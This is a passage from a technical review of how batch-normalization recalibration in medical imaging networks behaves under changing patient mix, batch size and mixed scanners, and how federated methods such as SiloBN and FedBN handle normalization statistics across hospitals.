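When a network moves to a new hospital, the scanner, the patients and the supply of images usually change together, so an ordinary test cannot show which change made recalibration succeed or fail. Some researchers have instead deliberately varied one property of the batch, but most of them used photographs. Much of the field also leaves the mix of cases out of its tests. For example, the 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues defines label shift but covers only changes in how images look. The most detailed medical test of patient mix is the fatty-liver ultrasound study by Vianna and colleagues, in which recalibration was harmless at one mix but disastrous at another.

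### Fatty-liver ultrasound with a chosen patient mix

Vianna and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish fatty livers from healthy ones, using biopsy results as the reference. Fatty livers appeared in 84% of the training images. For each test, they assembled images with a chosen share of fatty livers, computed new batch-normalization statistics on the whole set and scored the network on the same images. In the first test, every image came from the training hospital, so only the share of fatty livers differed from training. The table shows the accuracy.

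| Share of fatty livers in the batch | Stored statistics | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 84%, as in training | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| 100% | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 67.2% |
| 0% | 51.6% | 21.9% |

The unadapted network misclassified 48% of the images in the all-healthy batch as fatty, and recalibration raised this to 78%. In the all-fatty batch, the recalibrated network classified 84% of the images as fatty. Both shares are close to the 84% in the training set because recalibration standardizes each batch to look like a training batch, even when its mix of healthy and fatty images is different.

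The earlier worked example with two bell curves gives almost the same figures if 84% of its training cases are diseased. The cut-off that minimizes errors then lies one standard deviation below the training mean. After recalibration, any single-class batch has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 84% of its cases lie above the cut-off, whether healthy or diseased.

The first row of the table is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a program that called every image fatty would score 84% on that mix, slightly more than the network scored with either set of statistics. The table has no error bars, but the six percentages in the other rows are consistent with test sets of 64 images (33 of 64 is 51.6%, for example). If the sets were that small, the loss on the balanced batch was three images and could be chance, but the loss on the all-healthy batch was 19 images.

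The second test used the 550 images from another hospital, where the machine and the patients also differed. The last column of the table below gives results for a variant that recalibrates only some channels.

| Share of fatty livers in the batch | Stored statistics | Recalibrated | Selected channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69%, the site's own mix | 76.5% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 65.8% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
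| 0% | 34.6% | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| 100% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

Recalibration gained 5.6 points at the site's own mix, with a reported uncertainty of 4.2, and 6.4 points on the balanced batch. It lost 11.9 points on the all-healthy batch and 24.0 on the all-fatty one. The recalibrated network classified 77% of the healthy batch and 73% of the fatty batch as fatty, so its output did not distinguish a clinic with only healthy patients from one with only fatty-liver patients. The unadapted network was heavily biased toward fatty liver but did separate the two batches, classifying 65% of the healthy batch and 97% of the fatty batch as fatty. Tent lost as many points as recalibration on both single-class batches.

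Vianna and colleagues then added artificial speckle, the grainy noise typical of ultrasound, at four strengths. At the strongest, the accuracy lost to recalibration on the all-fatty batch shrank from 24.0 to 5.8 points, largely because the unadapted network's accuracy had fallen to 79.9%. On the all-healthy batch, recalibration now helped by 3 to 10 points, but accuracy stayed below 28%.

### What an artificial mix can show about a clinic

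Because the first test kept the hospital fixed, the patient mix is the only systematic explanation for the fall from 51.6% to 21.9%. The test did not measure how often a clinic would produce such a batch, and that depends on which of the three forms of recalibration the clinic uses.

A site-calibration pool that covers several weeks of patients would rarely contain a single class. More often, its class mix would differ moderately from the training mix. The tests provide little evidence about such differences. They include no mixes between 0% and 50% fatty livers, a range that would cover many general clinics.

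Batch-adapted inference is more likely to encounter the extreme cases. The training hospital's 199 patients supplied 7,529 images, about 38 each, so a batch of 32 images in scanning order could come from one person. Software that moves suspected emergencies to the top of the worklist can similarly produce early batches of mostly diseased patients and later batches of mostly healthy ones.

When a diagnosis applies to the whole patient, as with fatty liver, per-patient statistics come from a single class. The single-class batches in the ultrasound study, however, pooled many patients. Normalizing with one patient's statistics would also remove whatever distinguishes that patient from others with the same diagnosis, which could make the result better or worse. Vianna and colleagues did not test this.

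The healthy images also did not come from typical healthy people. The controls at the training hospital were under investigation for liver disease at a transplant center, and every patient at the second hospital had obesity. Selecting images by diagnosis changes the prevalence but does not reproduce the other ways a screening population differs. The second hospital had only about 17 healthy people, 31% of its 55 patients.

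These tests also leave out the step of site calibration where a hospital would freeze the statistics and apply them to later patients. The study instead scored the network on the images that had supplied the statistics. If the calibration pool were all healthy and the later patients were a normal mix, the network might produce many false alarms but few missed cases, as in the worked example, and an all-diseased pool would do the reverse.

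### How much imbalance recalibration can tolerate

Photographs allow a finer test because researchers can vary both the mix and the image quality. Vianna and colleagues tested a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using batches of 500 images. The table shows how many points of accuracy recalibration added or removed.

| Categories in the batch | No corruption | Medium corruption | Severe corruption |
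|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −75.1 | −60.5 | −42.2 |
| 3 | −32.4 | −19.4 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −15.2 | −4.9 | +9.0 |
| 10 | −1.6 | +10.8 | +25.2 |

With all ten categories present, recalibration helped even at the mildest level of corruption. With five categories, it clearly helped only at the most severe level. With one category, accuracy after recalibration was 17% to 20% at every level of corruption and without corruption, so the imbalance alone determined the result.

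Recalibration is therefore easier to justify when the new scanner has greatly reduced the network's accuracy, since there is more to gain and less to lose. In Dong and colleagues' single-image tests, adaptation also helped least when the network already worked well. The CIFAR-10 figures do not give a threshold for diagnosis, though, because a two-class problem has no equivalent of a batch with five categories out of ten.

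### Why the later layers do most of the damage

To find where the damage arises, Vianna and colleagues recalibrated the CIFAR-10 network only up to a chosen layer and kept the stored statistics in the rest. On clean images from a few categories, accuracy fell slowly as they extended recalibration through the early layers, then increasingly fast toward the end of the network. On corrupted images, stopping between the 8th and 15th of about 30 layers kept much of the benefit of recalibration for balanced batches. On unbalanced batches, stopping there did much better than full recalibration and often better than no adaptation.

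This fits their geometric explanation that classes form tight, separate clusters only in the last layers. In early layers the classes overlap, so a batch from one class has nearly the same mean as a batch from all classes.

They also listed the 10% of channels in each layer whose statistics changed most when they recalibrated on a single category, and did the same for all ten categories together. The two lists agreed more in the early layers than in the late ones. But the lists for two single categories, such as airplanes and cats, could differ substantially throughout the network. Stopping recalibration at a fixed layer therefore cannot protect every category equally, and the best layer to stop at was not obvious in advance.

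The depth tests were not repeated on ultrasound. Fat makes the liver look brighter on ultrasound, and early layers respond to brightness, so they may contribute more to diagnosing fatty liver than to telling airplanes from cats.

### Recalibrating only some of the channels

The variant in the last column of the second ultrasound table, called Hybrid-TTN, chooses channels by how strongly they respond to a class. It works in five steps:

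1. Before deployment, the developer runs labeled training images through the network one class at a time and records each channel's mean and standard deviation for that class.
2. For each channel and class, the software computes the squared difference between the class mean and the stored mean, plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A large total marks a channel that responds to the class.
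3. At the new hospital, it averages each channel's totals over the classes, weighting each class by its assumed share of the patients. At first it assumes equal shares.
4. In every normalization layer, the channels with the highest scores keep their stored statistics and the others receive target statistics. The share that keeps stored statistics rises in a straight line from 0% in the first layer to 100% in the last.
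5. The network classifies the images. The software uses the predicted class shares as new weights, then repeats steps 3 and 4 to produce the final prediction.

The procedure has no settings to tune and took 0.89 seconds, compared with 0.39 for ordinary recalibration. It requires labeled training data before deployment, so a hospital that buys a finished network cannot add it without the developer's help.

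Vianna and colleagues tested how much each part contributes on clean CIFAR-10 batches from a single category. Full recalibration lost 75.1 points on these batches. Keeping the depth rule but picking channels at random reduced the loss to 21.9. Scoring the channels with equal class shares reduced it to 14.1, using predicted shares reduced it to 8.0, and using the true shares reduced it to 7.8. The depth rule alone therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the total reduction. Knowing the true shares helped more on corrupted images, where the network's predictions are less reliable. At the most severe corruption, the variant gained 3.8 points with predicted shares and 8.1 with the true ones.

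On ultrasound, accuracy rose most on the all-healthy batch at the second hospital, from 34.6% to 63.6%. With the site's own mix, the variant gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.6 for full recalibration, so the protection removed most of the benefit there, although both figures have uncertainties above 4 points.

The method lost 21.4 points on the all-fatty batch. The scoring rule may be part of the reason. In the worked example with 84% of training cases diseased, the training mean already lies close to the diseased group, so the channel's total from step 2 is about 1.0 for the diseased class and 11.9 for the healthy class. If the network first predicts that nearly everyone at the new hospital is diseased, the channel scores near 1.0 and is more likely to receive new statistics, which would make the network miss 16% of diseased cases. The unadapted network was also hard to beat on this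 batch because it was already biased toward predicting fatty liver, the correct label for every image.

### Other corrections for prevalence

Other researchers have tried to make the statistics themselves independent of prevalence. *pFedBBN* (2025) keeps a separate running mean and variance for each class and averages them with equal weight, so a common class cannot dominate. In the original worked example, where the healthy and diseased groups average 1 and 7 on the new scanner, equal weighting gives the correct cut-off of 4 at any prevalence.

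The equal-weight mean assumes that the class assignments are right and that both classes are present. The hospital has no labels, so the assignments come from the predictions of a second copy of the network, called the teacher. If the new scanner causes the teacher to put a quarter of healthy cases in the diseased group, the mean is wrong. Once the classes are assigned, the calculation is the same as the resampling described earlier, so it also fails when no patient has the disease.

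The second assumption is that the training classes were balanced. The ultrasound network learned its weights with statistics from a set of images of which 84% were fatty. In the corresponding version of the worked example, about 59% of healthy cases on the original scanner would be flagged with an equal-weight mean and variance, compared with about 6% with the stored statistics. Weighting each class by its share of the training set would avoid this increase.

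LAME, one of the methods that Vianna and colleagues compared, leaves the statistics alone and corrects the network's output. At the second hospital it classified almost every image as fatty, so its accuracy was 100% on the all-fatty batch and 0.6% on the all-healthy one. Another method, DELTA, reweights classes and smooths the statistics over successive batches. When tested on one batch at a time, it gave the same results as plain recalibration on the ultrasound images without added noise. Vianna and colleagues acknowledge that DELTA is designed for a stream of many batches, so this was not a fair test of it.

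*Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) adds a component, which the developer must train before deployment, to adjust the network to the target's estimated class shares. The paper also reports that controlling the bias in the batch statistics was crucial, so adjusting for class shares did not make up for distorted statistics. The normalization layers that controlled this bias were very sensitive to their settings, which a hospital could not tune without labels.

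*Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (2022) applies output correction to medical images. It trains several different classifiers on one training set and, at the new site, combines them according to how consistent their predictions are. The tests covered staging of liver fibrosis and grading of COVID-19 severity. Accuracy fell when the class proportions changed, and the method improved it on every test set. The method addresses these changes, and the results do not show how it would perform on a new scanner.

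Garg and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that correction can make recalibration work. Once they added the resampling and reweighting described earlier, recalibration was among the methods that beat the unadapted network. Most of these corrections estimate the class shares from the network's own predictions, which are least reliable when a large scanner change makes recalibration attractive. A hospital that knows its prevalence from biopsy or billing records could use that figure instead.

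### Lesion burden

In segmentation, the equivalent of an unbalanced batch is a scan in which the lesion fills an unusually large or small part of the volume. Based on the worked example, per-volume statistics would make a network miss part of a large lesion and mark healthy tissue as lesion when the lesion is small. None of the segmentation studies described so far deliberately varied lesion burden while keeping the scanner the same, and such a test may not exist.

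The available evidence is indirect. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) reports that using batch-normalization statistics from a single test image made breast tumor segmentation on MRI less accurate. The paper attributes this to one image being too small a sample of the new hospital's scans. Tumors also fill little of the scanned volume, which could have contributed, but the comparison does not separate the two causes.

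*Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (2025) shows that image content unrelated to the target can affect a network's output. It studies large biological images that the software cuts into tiles, and compares the network's output using stored statistics with its output using statistics from the current batch. The outlines differed even though the images were the same and no scanner had changed, mainly in noisier areas and where the background contained a bright line. The paper attributes this to small training batches, which produce stored statistics that differ from those the network used during training.

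A developer could test this directly on labeled scans from the training hospital. The scans would be grouped according to the share of the volume that lesions fill, and stored and per-volume statistics would be compared in each group. If the prediction is right, the accuracy lost by using per-volume statistics should grow toward both ends of the range. Scans without lesions need a separate measure, such as the falsely outlined volume, because their Dice score is 0 whether the model wrongly outlines one voxel or a large region.

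### Batch size

Experiments on batch size vary the training batch size, which determines how noisy the statistics are while the network learns its weights, and the test batch size, which determines how well the new statistics describe the target.

*Normalization in Training U-Net for 2D Biomedical Semantic Segmentation* (2018) compared stored statistics with statistics from the test images on three datasets, using small, medium and large batches. The test images' own statistics gave better outlines in most experiments, except on CT scans of the aorta with medium and large batches. This may be because CT has a calibrated intensity scale, which makes stored statistics more likely to suit a new scan. The study aimed to find good training settings, not to test a new hospital, so its results indicate only that test-image statistics are not harmful in themselves.

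The clearest medical evidence on how many target images are needed is still the Camelyon17 experiment described earlier, in which ten balanced patches gave most of the benefit. The single-image tests by Dong and colleagues gave mixed results. None of these studies varied the number of patients separately from the number of images, although the number of patients matters more for a diagnosis. At the ultrasound training hospital, 142 of the 199 patients had fatty liver, so about 7% of batches with images from eight randomly chosen patients would contain no healthy liver.

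Tests on ordinary photographs vary the test batch systematically. *TTN* (2023) trained a segmentation network with batches of eight and tested it on four datasets not used in training. When the network used statistics from the test batch alone, it lost accuracy at batch sizes below eight. Blending those statistics with the stored training statistics, using a separate weight for each channel, performed almost equally well with batches of two, four and eight. Developers set these weights before deployment using artificially altered images, so the blend's performance depends on how well those alterations represent the real change of site.

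*From Question to Exploration* (2023) tested segmentation with batches of one to ten images and found that larger batches improved adaptation but did not solve its problems. Medical segmentation probably needs larger batches than these results suggest, or statistics from the whole volume. Ten slices from one scan may not contain the organ, while ten photographs usually contain most of the objects a network has to outline.

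### Batches that mix scanners

When two scanners in a radiology department share a worklist, a batch would often include cases from both. The worked example shows the effect of a shared mean when half the cases come from the original scanner and half from the new one, half of each group is diseased, and the network recalibrates on all the cases together.

| Statistics | Original scanner: healthy flagged / diseased missed | New scanner: healthy flagged / diseased missed |
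|---|---|---|
| Stored | 2.3% / 2.3% | 25% / 0.04% |
| One set from the mixed batch | 0.1% / 16% | 9% / 0.4% |
| One set for each scanner | 2.3% / 2.3% | 2.3% / 2.3% |

Mixing removes most of the new scanner's false alarms but makes the network miss 16% of diseased patients on the scanner where it used to work well. The average error over both scanners falls only from 7.5% to 6.4%. Schneider and colleagues similarly found that recalibrating on mixed corruptions left the error almost unchanged.

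Larger batches do not fix the problem of mixed data. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) ran Tent on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption mixed together, using batches of 32 to 1,024 images. Accuracy rose with batch size but stayed below the average that Tent reached when it adapted to each corruption separately. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the mixture's statistics, but they still average over 15 corruptions, and each image has only one.

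Separating the images by normalizing each one with others that have similar features works better. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) tests this on batches of 64 with varying numbers of corruption types. It reports accuracy about 16% higher than RoTTA, an earlier method designed for changing conditions, and about 5% higher than the best previous method.

The most informative recent test of separate statistics is in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki, 2026). The setting resembles a hospital that buys a new scanner and keeps the old ones. A network trains on a series of image collections, adapts to unlabeled images from a new one, and must then classify images from all of them. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks for networks with batch normalization that kept no old training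 images.

| Statistics used at test time | Earlier collections | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.6% | 30.4% |
| Adapted to the new collection, applied to every image | 39.3% | 56.4% |
| Separate batches, each with its own statistics | 64.7% | 56.7% |
| Adaptation weighted for each image | 58.6% | 55.1% |

Adapting to the new collection raised accuracy on it by 26 points but lowered accuracy on the collection the network had learned most recently by 27.5 points. The adaptation methods in the second row also change some weights, but Li Combeau and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the shared statistics. Almost all the damage disappeared when each batch came from one collection and used its own statistics. The same network scored clearly lower on batches that mixed collections than on batches from one collection. None of the six benchmarks appears to be medical,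 and the literature seems to lack tests that mix real scanners or body regions in one medical batch. Mixing body regions could be harder than mixing scanners, since a chest and a knee differ in content as well as in brightness.

The last row is DOSE, the paper's own method. It records the mean and variance of a few simple features for each collection, estimates the probability that a new image comes from the newest collection, and weights the adaptation by that probability. DOSE assumes that each collection's images arrive unmixed at least once, so that it can record their statistics separately.

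Hospitals usually know which scanner produced a scan, because the file header normally names the machine and often the protocol. Software could therefore keep separate statistics for each scanner. This solves the problem of mixed scanners but can bring back the problem of patient mix. An emergency department scans sicker patients than an outpatient clinic, and separate statistics would treat that difference as if the machines had caused it. In the worked example, suppose both departments have scanners identical to the one used in training, but prevalence is 30% in the emergency department and 5% in the outpatient clinic. Recalibrating each scanner separately would set the cut-off at 1.2 in the emergency department and 0.2 in the clinic. A patient with a value of 0.7 would then test negative in the emergency department and positive in the clinic.

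## Federated learning experiments with normalization kept at each hospital

Hospitals can also keep separate statistics while a network is still learning. In federated learning, they train one network together without pooling their images. A central server sends every hospital the same network, and each hospital trains its copy on its own labeled images for a short time. The hospitals return the changed weights, the server averages them, and the next round starts from the average. In the standard method, FedAvg, a hospital that holds n_k of the n training images counts in proportion:

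shared weights = Σ (n_k / n) · weights from hospital k

Plain FedAvg averages the learned scale γ and offset β of each batch normalization layer across hospitals, along with the means and variances that each hospital measured on its own images. SiloBN and FedBN, the two main alternatives, leave some or all of these values at each hospital.

### What goes wrong when the server averages the statistics

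Suppose two hospitals of equal size train together, each with one of the scanners from the first worked example. The channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 at the first hospital, and mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1.5 at the second. The server averages the means to 2.75 and the variances to 1.63, but the channel's variance across both hospitals' images is 2.19. As with the patches of a single scan, averaging the variances leaves out the spread between the means, which is 0.75² = 0.56 here. This missing term grows with the difference between the hospitals' means.

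Correcting the variance solves only part of the problem. With a mean of 2.75 and the correct standard deviation of 1.48, average tissue normalizes to −0.51 at the first hospital and +0.51 at the second. During training, average tissue was at 0 in both places because each hospital normalized its batches with their own statistics. The finished network therefore receives different inputs at each hospital than it did in training.

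### SiloBN

Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues (2020), in *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets*, proposed keeping the means and variances local and sharing everything else. Each round of SiloBN has four steps:

1. The server sends all hospitals the same convolution weights and the same γ and β for every normalization layer.
2. Each hospital trains on a few batches of its own images, normalizes them with their own statistics, and updates its stored means and variances.
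3. The hospital returns the weights, γ and β, and keeps the means and variances.
4. The server averages what it receives and starts the next round.

At the end, every hospital has the same learned weights with its own statistics.

The experiments tested the method on lymph-node tiles from Camelyon16, which came from two hospitals, and Camelyon17, with about 141,000 and 38,000 training tiles respectively. They used a small convolutional network with and without batch normalization, and each training run was repeated five times. The table shows the AUC on held-out tiles, averaged over the participating hospitals. In the federated runs, each hospital trained on ten batches per round.

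| Training method | Camelyon16 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled images, with batch normalization | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Each hospital alone, with batch normalization | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| FedAvg, statistics averaged | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| SiloBN | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| FedAvg, no batch normalization | 0.92 | 0.89 |

On Camelyon16, averaging the batch-normalization statistics performed worse than training without collaboration, while SiloBN performed as well as training on pooled images. The differences on Camelyon17 are less certain, with reported uncertainties of 0.07 to 0.22.

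The last row weakens the case for SiloBN, because removing batch normalization worked about as well. Andreux and colleagues note that their network was shallower than standard ones and did better without batch normalization, a setup they call not entirely realistic. The version without it was also more sensitive to the training schedule. With one batch per round instead of ten, its AUC on Camelyon16 fell to 0.62, while SiloBN stayed at 0.94. But the version without batch normalization trained for only 5,000 rounds, against 21,875 for SiloBN, so shorter training may explain part of the gap.

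### FedBN

FedBN keeps the whole normalization layer at the hospital, including γ and β. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FedBN*, describe a simple change to FedAvg:

1. Each hospital trains all the layers of its copy on its own labeled images.
2. The server averages the weights of every layer except the batch normalization layers.
3. Each hospital combines the new shared weights with its own γ, β, means and variances, and continues training.

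The local γ and β give FedBN an ability that SiloBN lacks. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners but different shares of diseased patients, so that their means and variances differ for reasons unrelated to the equipment. Hospital k can then learn γ = σ_k/σ and β = (μ_k − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation common to all hospitals. Its layer computes

(σ_k/σ) · (x − μ_k)/σ_k + (μ_k − μ)/σ = (x − μ)/σ

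which is the same function at every hospital. The layer has undone a correction that should not have happened. SiloBN cannot do this within the layer, because all its hospitals share one γ and one β. FedBN needs labels to learn the right values, though, and a hospital with few labeled cases may learn poor ones.

Li and colleagues also proved that FedBN's training error falls at least as fast as FedAvg's. The proof assumes a very wide two-layer network and hospitals that average parameters after every training step, and it does not address accuracy on new patients.

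Their one medical experiment used ABIDE I, a collection of functional MRI scans from people with autism and healthy volunteers. The network's input was 5,995 numbers describing how strongly brain regions are connected, not the images themselves. It had three fully connected layers, two of them followed by batch normalization. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, at the four largest sites: New York University (NYU), the University of Michigan (UM), the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Utah School of Medicine (USM).

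| Site | People | Share with autism | Trained alone | FedAvg | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | 167 | 44% | 58.0 | 62.7 | 65.6 |
| UM | 88 | 49% | 64.3 | 70.7 | 68.6 |
| UCLA | 63 | 59% | 57.3 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| USM | 52 | 63% | 73.4 | 73.1 | 75.1 |

FedBN beat FedAvg at three of the four sites, but its average gain of 0.9 points was smaller than the variation between runs, which ranged from 1.0 to 2.9 points. Each person supplied between 85 and 265 overlapping segments of the same recording, so the effective sample size is closer to the 370 people than to the tens of thousands of segments.

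The paper's larger gains came from data that look very different across sources. On five collections of handwritten and printed digits, FedBN raised accuracy from 62.9% to 71.0% on photographed house numbers, but by only 0.7 to 1.5 points on the other four.

### Medical comparisons from 2026

*FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods and 11 other federated methods on nine segmentation tasks. It treated each hospital, device or public collection as one participant. The table shows Dice scores averaged over the participants in each task.

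| Task | Trained alone | FedAvg | SiloBN | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer tissue, three slide scanners | 71.5 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 74.4 |
| Polyps, endoscopy | 75.6 | 74.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Retinal vessels, photographs | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.1 | 75.7 |
| Right ventricle of the heart, MRI | 79.0 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Eyelid glands, infrared | 76.1 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Brain tumor, MRI | 82.8 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
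| Pancreas, MRI | 47.5 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| Breast tumor, ultrasound | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| Prostate, MRI | 79.4 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

On average, FedBN gained 7.6, 3.9 and 2.7 points over FedAvg on the three tasks that use color images, where stain, lighting or camera changes the picture most visibly. On the other six tasks, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.7. These results support a narrower claim than that of Zhu and colleagues, who call FedBN the most robust method overall. The largest gain is the least certain, because each slide scanner supplied 60 images, about 12 of them for testing, and FedAvg's score on one scanner varied by 9 points between runs.

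A hospital can do worse by joining federated training even if it keeps its own normalization layers. For one of the five polyp collections, training on its data alone gave a score of 71.6, compared with 60.2 for FedBN and 49.7 for FedAvg. That collection's images evidently differed from the others in ways that separate normalization layers could not correct.

FedRDN gives every participant the same network but varies the training images by randomly adding image statistics from the whole federation. It scored 75.0 on the tissue scanners and 78.9 on polyps, slightly above FedBN on both. This advantage did not hold on retinal vessels, where FedRDN scored 73.1, no better than FedAvg.

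FedBN's results also depend on how often the hospitals exchange weights. Zhu and colleagues kept total training fixed but cut the number of rounds from 400 to 50, so each hospital trained longer between exchanges. FedBN's polyp score fell from 80.8 to 76.2, but its retinal vessel score hardly changed.

### When hospitals differ in their patients

Li and colleagues designed FedBN for hospitals whose images look different but whose mix of diagnoses is similar. The mix is rarely that similar, and it affects the local statistics, as explained earlier. In Andreux and colleagues' Camelyon17 training tiles, tumor made up 15% at one hospital and 71% at another. If those two hospitals had identical stains and scanners, and a channel averaged 0 in healthy tissue and 4 in tumor, as in the worked example, SiloBN would subtract about 0.6 at the first hospital and 2.8 at the second. A tile with a value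 of 1.5 would be above average at the first and below average at the second, so the shared weights would treat it differently.

Their scores would hardly show this shift, because they computed the AUC separately for each hospital. A laboratory that uses one cut-off for every hospital would notice it.

Guerraoui, Pinot and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning*, show the extreme case with artificial data. Ten participants each hold examples of a single class, and the classes form separate clusters around a circle. If one computer normalizes all the data together, the clusters shrink but stay apart. If each participant subtracts its own mean, all ten clusters center on the same point and no classifier can separate them. This would resemble a federation between a cancer center that contributes only tumors and a screening clinic that contributes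 only healthy tissue.

Their remedy, Federated BatchNorm, does the opposite of FedBN and gives everyone the same statistics:

1. The server sends all participants one shared mean and variance per channel.
2. Each participant normalizes its training batches with these shared values instead of the batch's own.
3. It also measures the mean and variance of its batch, uses them to update its copy of the shared values, and sends the result back.
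4. The server averages the means and the variances, and adds the missing term for the distance between the participants' means.

The Federated BatchNorm experiments used CIFAR-10 with ten participants. When each participant held photographs of only one category, Federated BatchNorm reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on pooled data. Plain averaging of the statistics reached about 17%. FixBN, an earlier method that switches from batch statistics to the averaged ones partway through training, reached 75%. When at least 30% of each participant's images were a random sample of all categories, the methods performed about equally.

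FedBN assumes that sites differ mainly in their images. Participants in the CIFAR-10 test instead had different labels but the same kind of photographs, so there was no scanner difference to correct. Matching pooled training is also a limited goal when scanners differ, because one shared mean and variance can suit neither machine. Federated BatchNorm therefore protects against differences in patients and FedBN against differences in equipment, but real hospitals usually differ in both.

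Sharing statistics also lets one participant's mistake affect the others. When three of the ten participants sent the negative of their true mean, plain averaging stayed at chance, about 10% accuracy. Federated BatchNorm's accuracy rose to nearly 70% and then fell, but it recovered almost fully when the server took the median instead of the average of the reported statistics. In SiloBN and FedBN, wrong statistics at one hospital stay there, although that hospital's weights still enter the shared average.

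Zhu and colleagues provide the closest medical test of shared normalization. Their benchmark includes PN, a method in which participants learn common normalization values as ordinary weights. PN beat FedAvg on the tissue scanners, 74.1 to 66.8, but did far worse on the three-dimensional MRI tasks, with 31.5 against 61.0 on the pancreas and 60.1 against 82.4 on the heart. PN is not Federated BatchNorm, so these failures may not carry over, but they show that shared normalization can hurt performance.

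Another option is to use a layer that needs no stored statistics. In *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios*, Casella, Esposito and colleagues (2023) compared five normalization layers under FedAvg on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Group and layer normalization consistently beat batch normalization. Because the comparison used only FedAvg, it does not establish that they would also beat SiloBN or FedBN, and neither dataset is medical. Still, a federation starting from scratch with either layer would not have to decide whose statistics to use.

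### Hospitals outside the federation

Results at a hospital that took part in the federated training are weaker evidence about label-free recalibration than results at a hospital that did not, because the participating hospital has labels and its images helped shape the shared weights.

SiloBN's models all have the same learned weights, so an outside hospital needs only its own target statistics to get a model by ordinary recalibration. Andreux and colleagues tested this by training on the two Camelyon16 hospitals and recalibrating for each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. They compared SiloBN with the network without batch normalization, trained with FedAvg and not adapted. That network had an average AUC of 0.92, ranging from 0.86 to 0.98 across the five hospitals. SiloBN had a higher average AUC, with less variation between hospitals and between training runs.

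With an average of 0.92, the gain could be at most 0.08. The networks differed in both architecture and adaptation, so the result does not isolate the effect of the new statistics. Two of the five hospitals had also supplied Camelyon16, so only three were new to the network.

FedBN does not produce a complete model for a hospital outside the federation. The new hospital can compute means and variances from its own images, but it has no γ or β, because each member learned its own and never sent them to the server. If the new hospital has labels and joins the training, it can learn its own. Otherwise, Li and colleagues suggest using the average of the members' γ and β.

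This average may not work well with the shared weights, because each hospital learned its γ and β together with its own statistics and none trained with the averaged values. Li and colleagues tested it only on handwritten digits that software had thickened, thinned, swollen or broken. FedBN scored 92.5% and 94.6% on the two altered sets, compared with 91.3% and 93.6% for FedAvg. Li and colleagues describe the results as generally comparable.

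The prostate MRI study described earlier instead fills the same gap by giving a new hospital the normalization layers of the most similar training hospital. In a federation, at least one member would have to disclose its whole normalization layer.

Zhu and colleagues tested methods on five collections that no participant had used for training, but included only methods that produce one shared network, which excluded FedBN and SiloBN. FedAvg scored between 63 and 82 on these collections. FedLWS scored highest on both sets of retinal photographs and on prostate MRI but only 20.7 on polyps, so a method's success on one kind of image does not reliably predict its success on another.

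Federated models can perform much worse on data from outside the federation even without batch normalization. In *FedHisto-PAST*, Shahriar, Hafiz and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on modules for a frozen pathology foundation model to classify lung tissue in a simulated federation of five participants. All their main methods were nearly perfect on test images from the federation's own data, but the proposed method had a balanced accuracy of 0.73 on an outside collection, which they had already consulted during development. Systems of this type use a transformer, so SiloBN and FedBN do not apply to them directly.

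### What local statistics protect and what they reveal

Andreux and colleagues argue that SiloBN improves privacy because the server never holds the complete model. Many attacks that try to recover training data work best with access to every parameter, so withholding some parameters can only make these attacks harder. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for FedBN. Both groups left measuring the effect to future work. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (Mao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 20 methods, including FedBN, on 22 medical datasets for privacy protection, accuracy and efficiency.

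The statistics that SiloBN keeps at each hospital are fairly easy to approximate. The server could recalibrate the shared layers on public images from a similar scanner, much as an outside hospital does on its own images. The result would not equal a member's true statistics, but it may be close enough for an attack. FedBN withholds more because it also keeps γ and β local, and these depend on labels as well as images. A federation gives up some of this protection if it releases the averaged γ and β so that outside hospitals can use the model.

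The weights that hospitals do send can also carry information about patients. Shahriar and colleagues state that keeping images local is not a formal privacy guarantee. They list mechanisms that a federation would have to add, such as differential privacy, which uses noise so that one patient's data barely changes what a hospital shares, and secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined contribution of all hospitals.

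A hospital's statistics are sensitive for two further reasons. If its scanner matches the source, they can reveal how common a disease is among its patients, and successive versions can expose a single patient. Suppose a pool of 50 equally weighted patients has a mean of 0.40 in the worked example's channel, and adding one more raises the mean to 0.4706. The new patient's value must be 51 × 0.4706 − 50 × 0.40 = 4.0, the average for diseased cases. This calculation needs both versions and one added patient, so a hospital can prevent it by keeping the statistics to itself or by replacing the whole pool at each update. The same precaution applies to site calibration outside a federation if the hospital sends its statistics back to the vendor.

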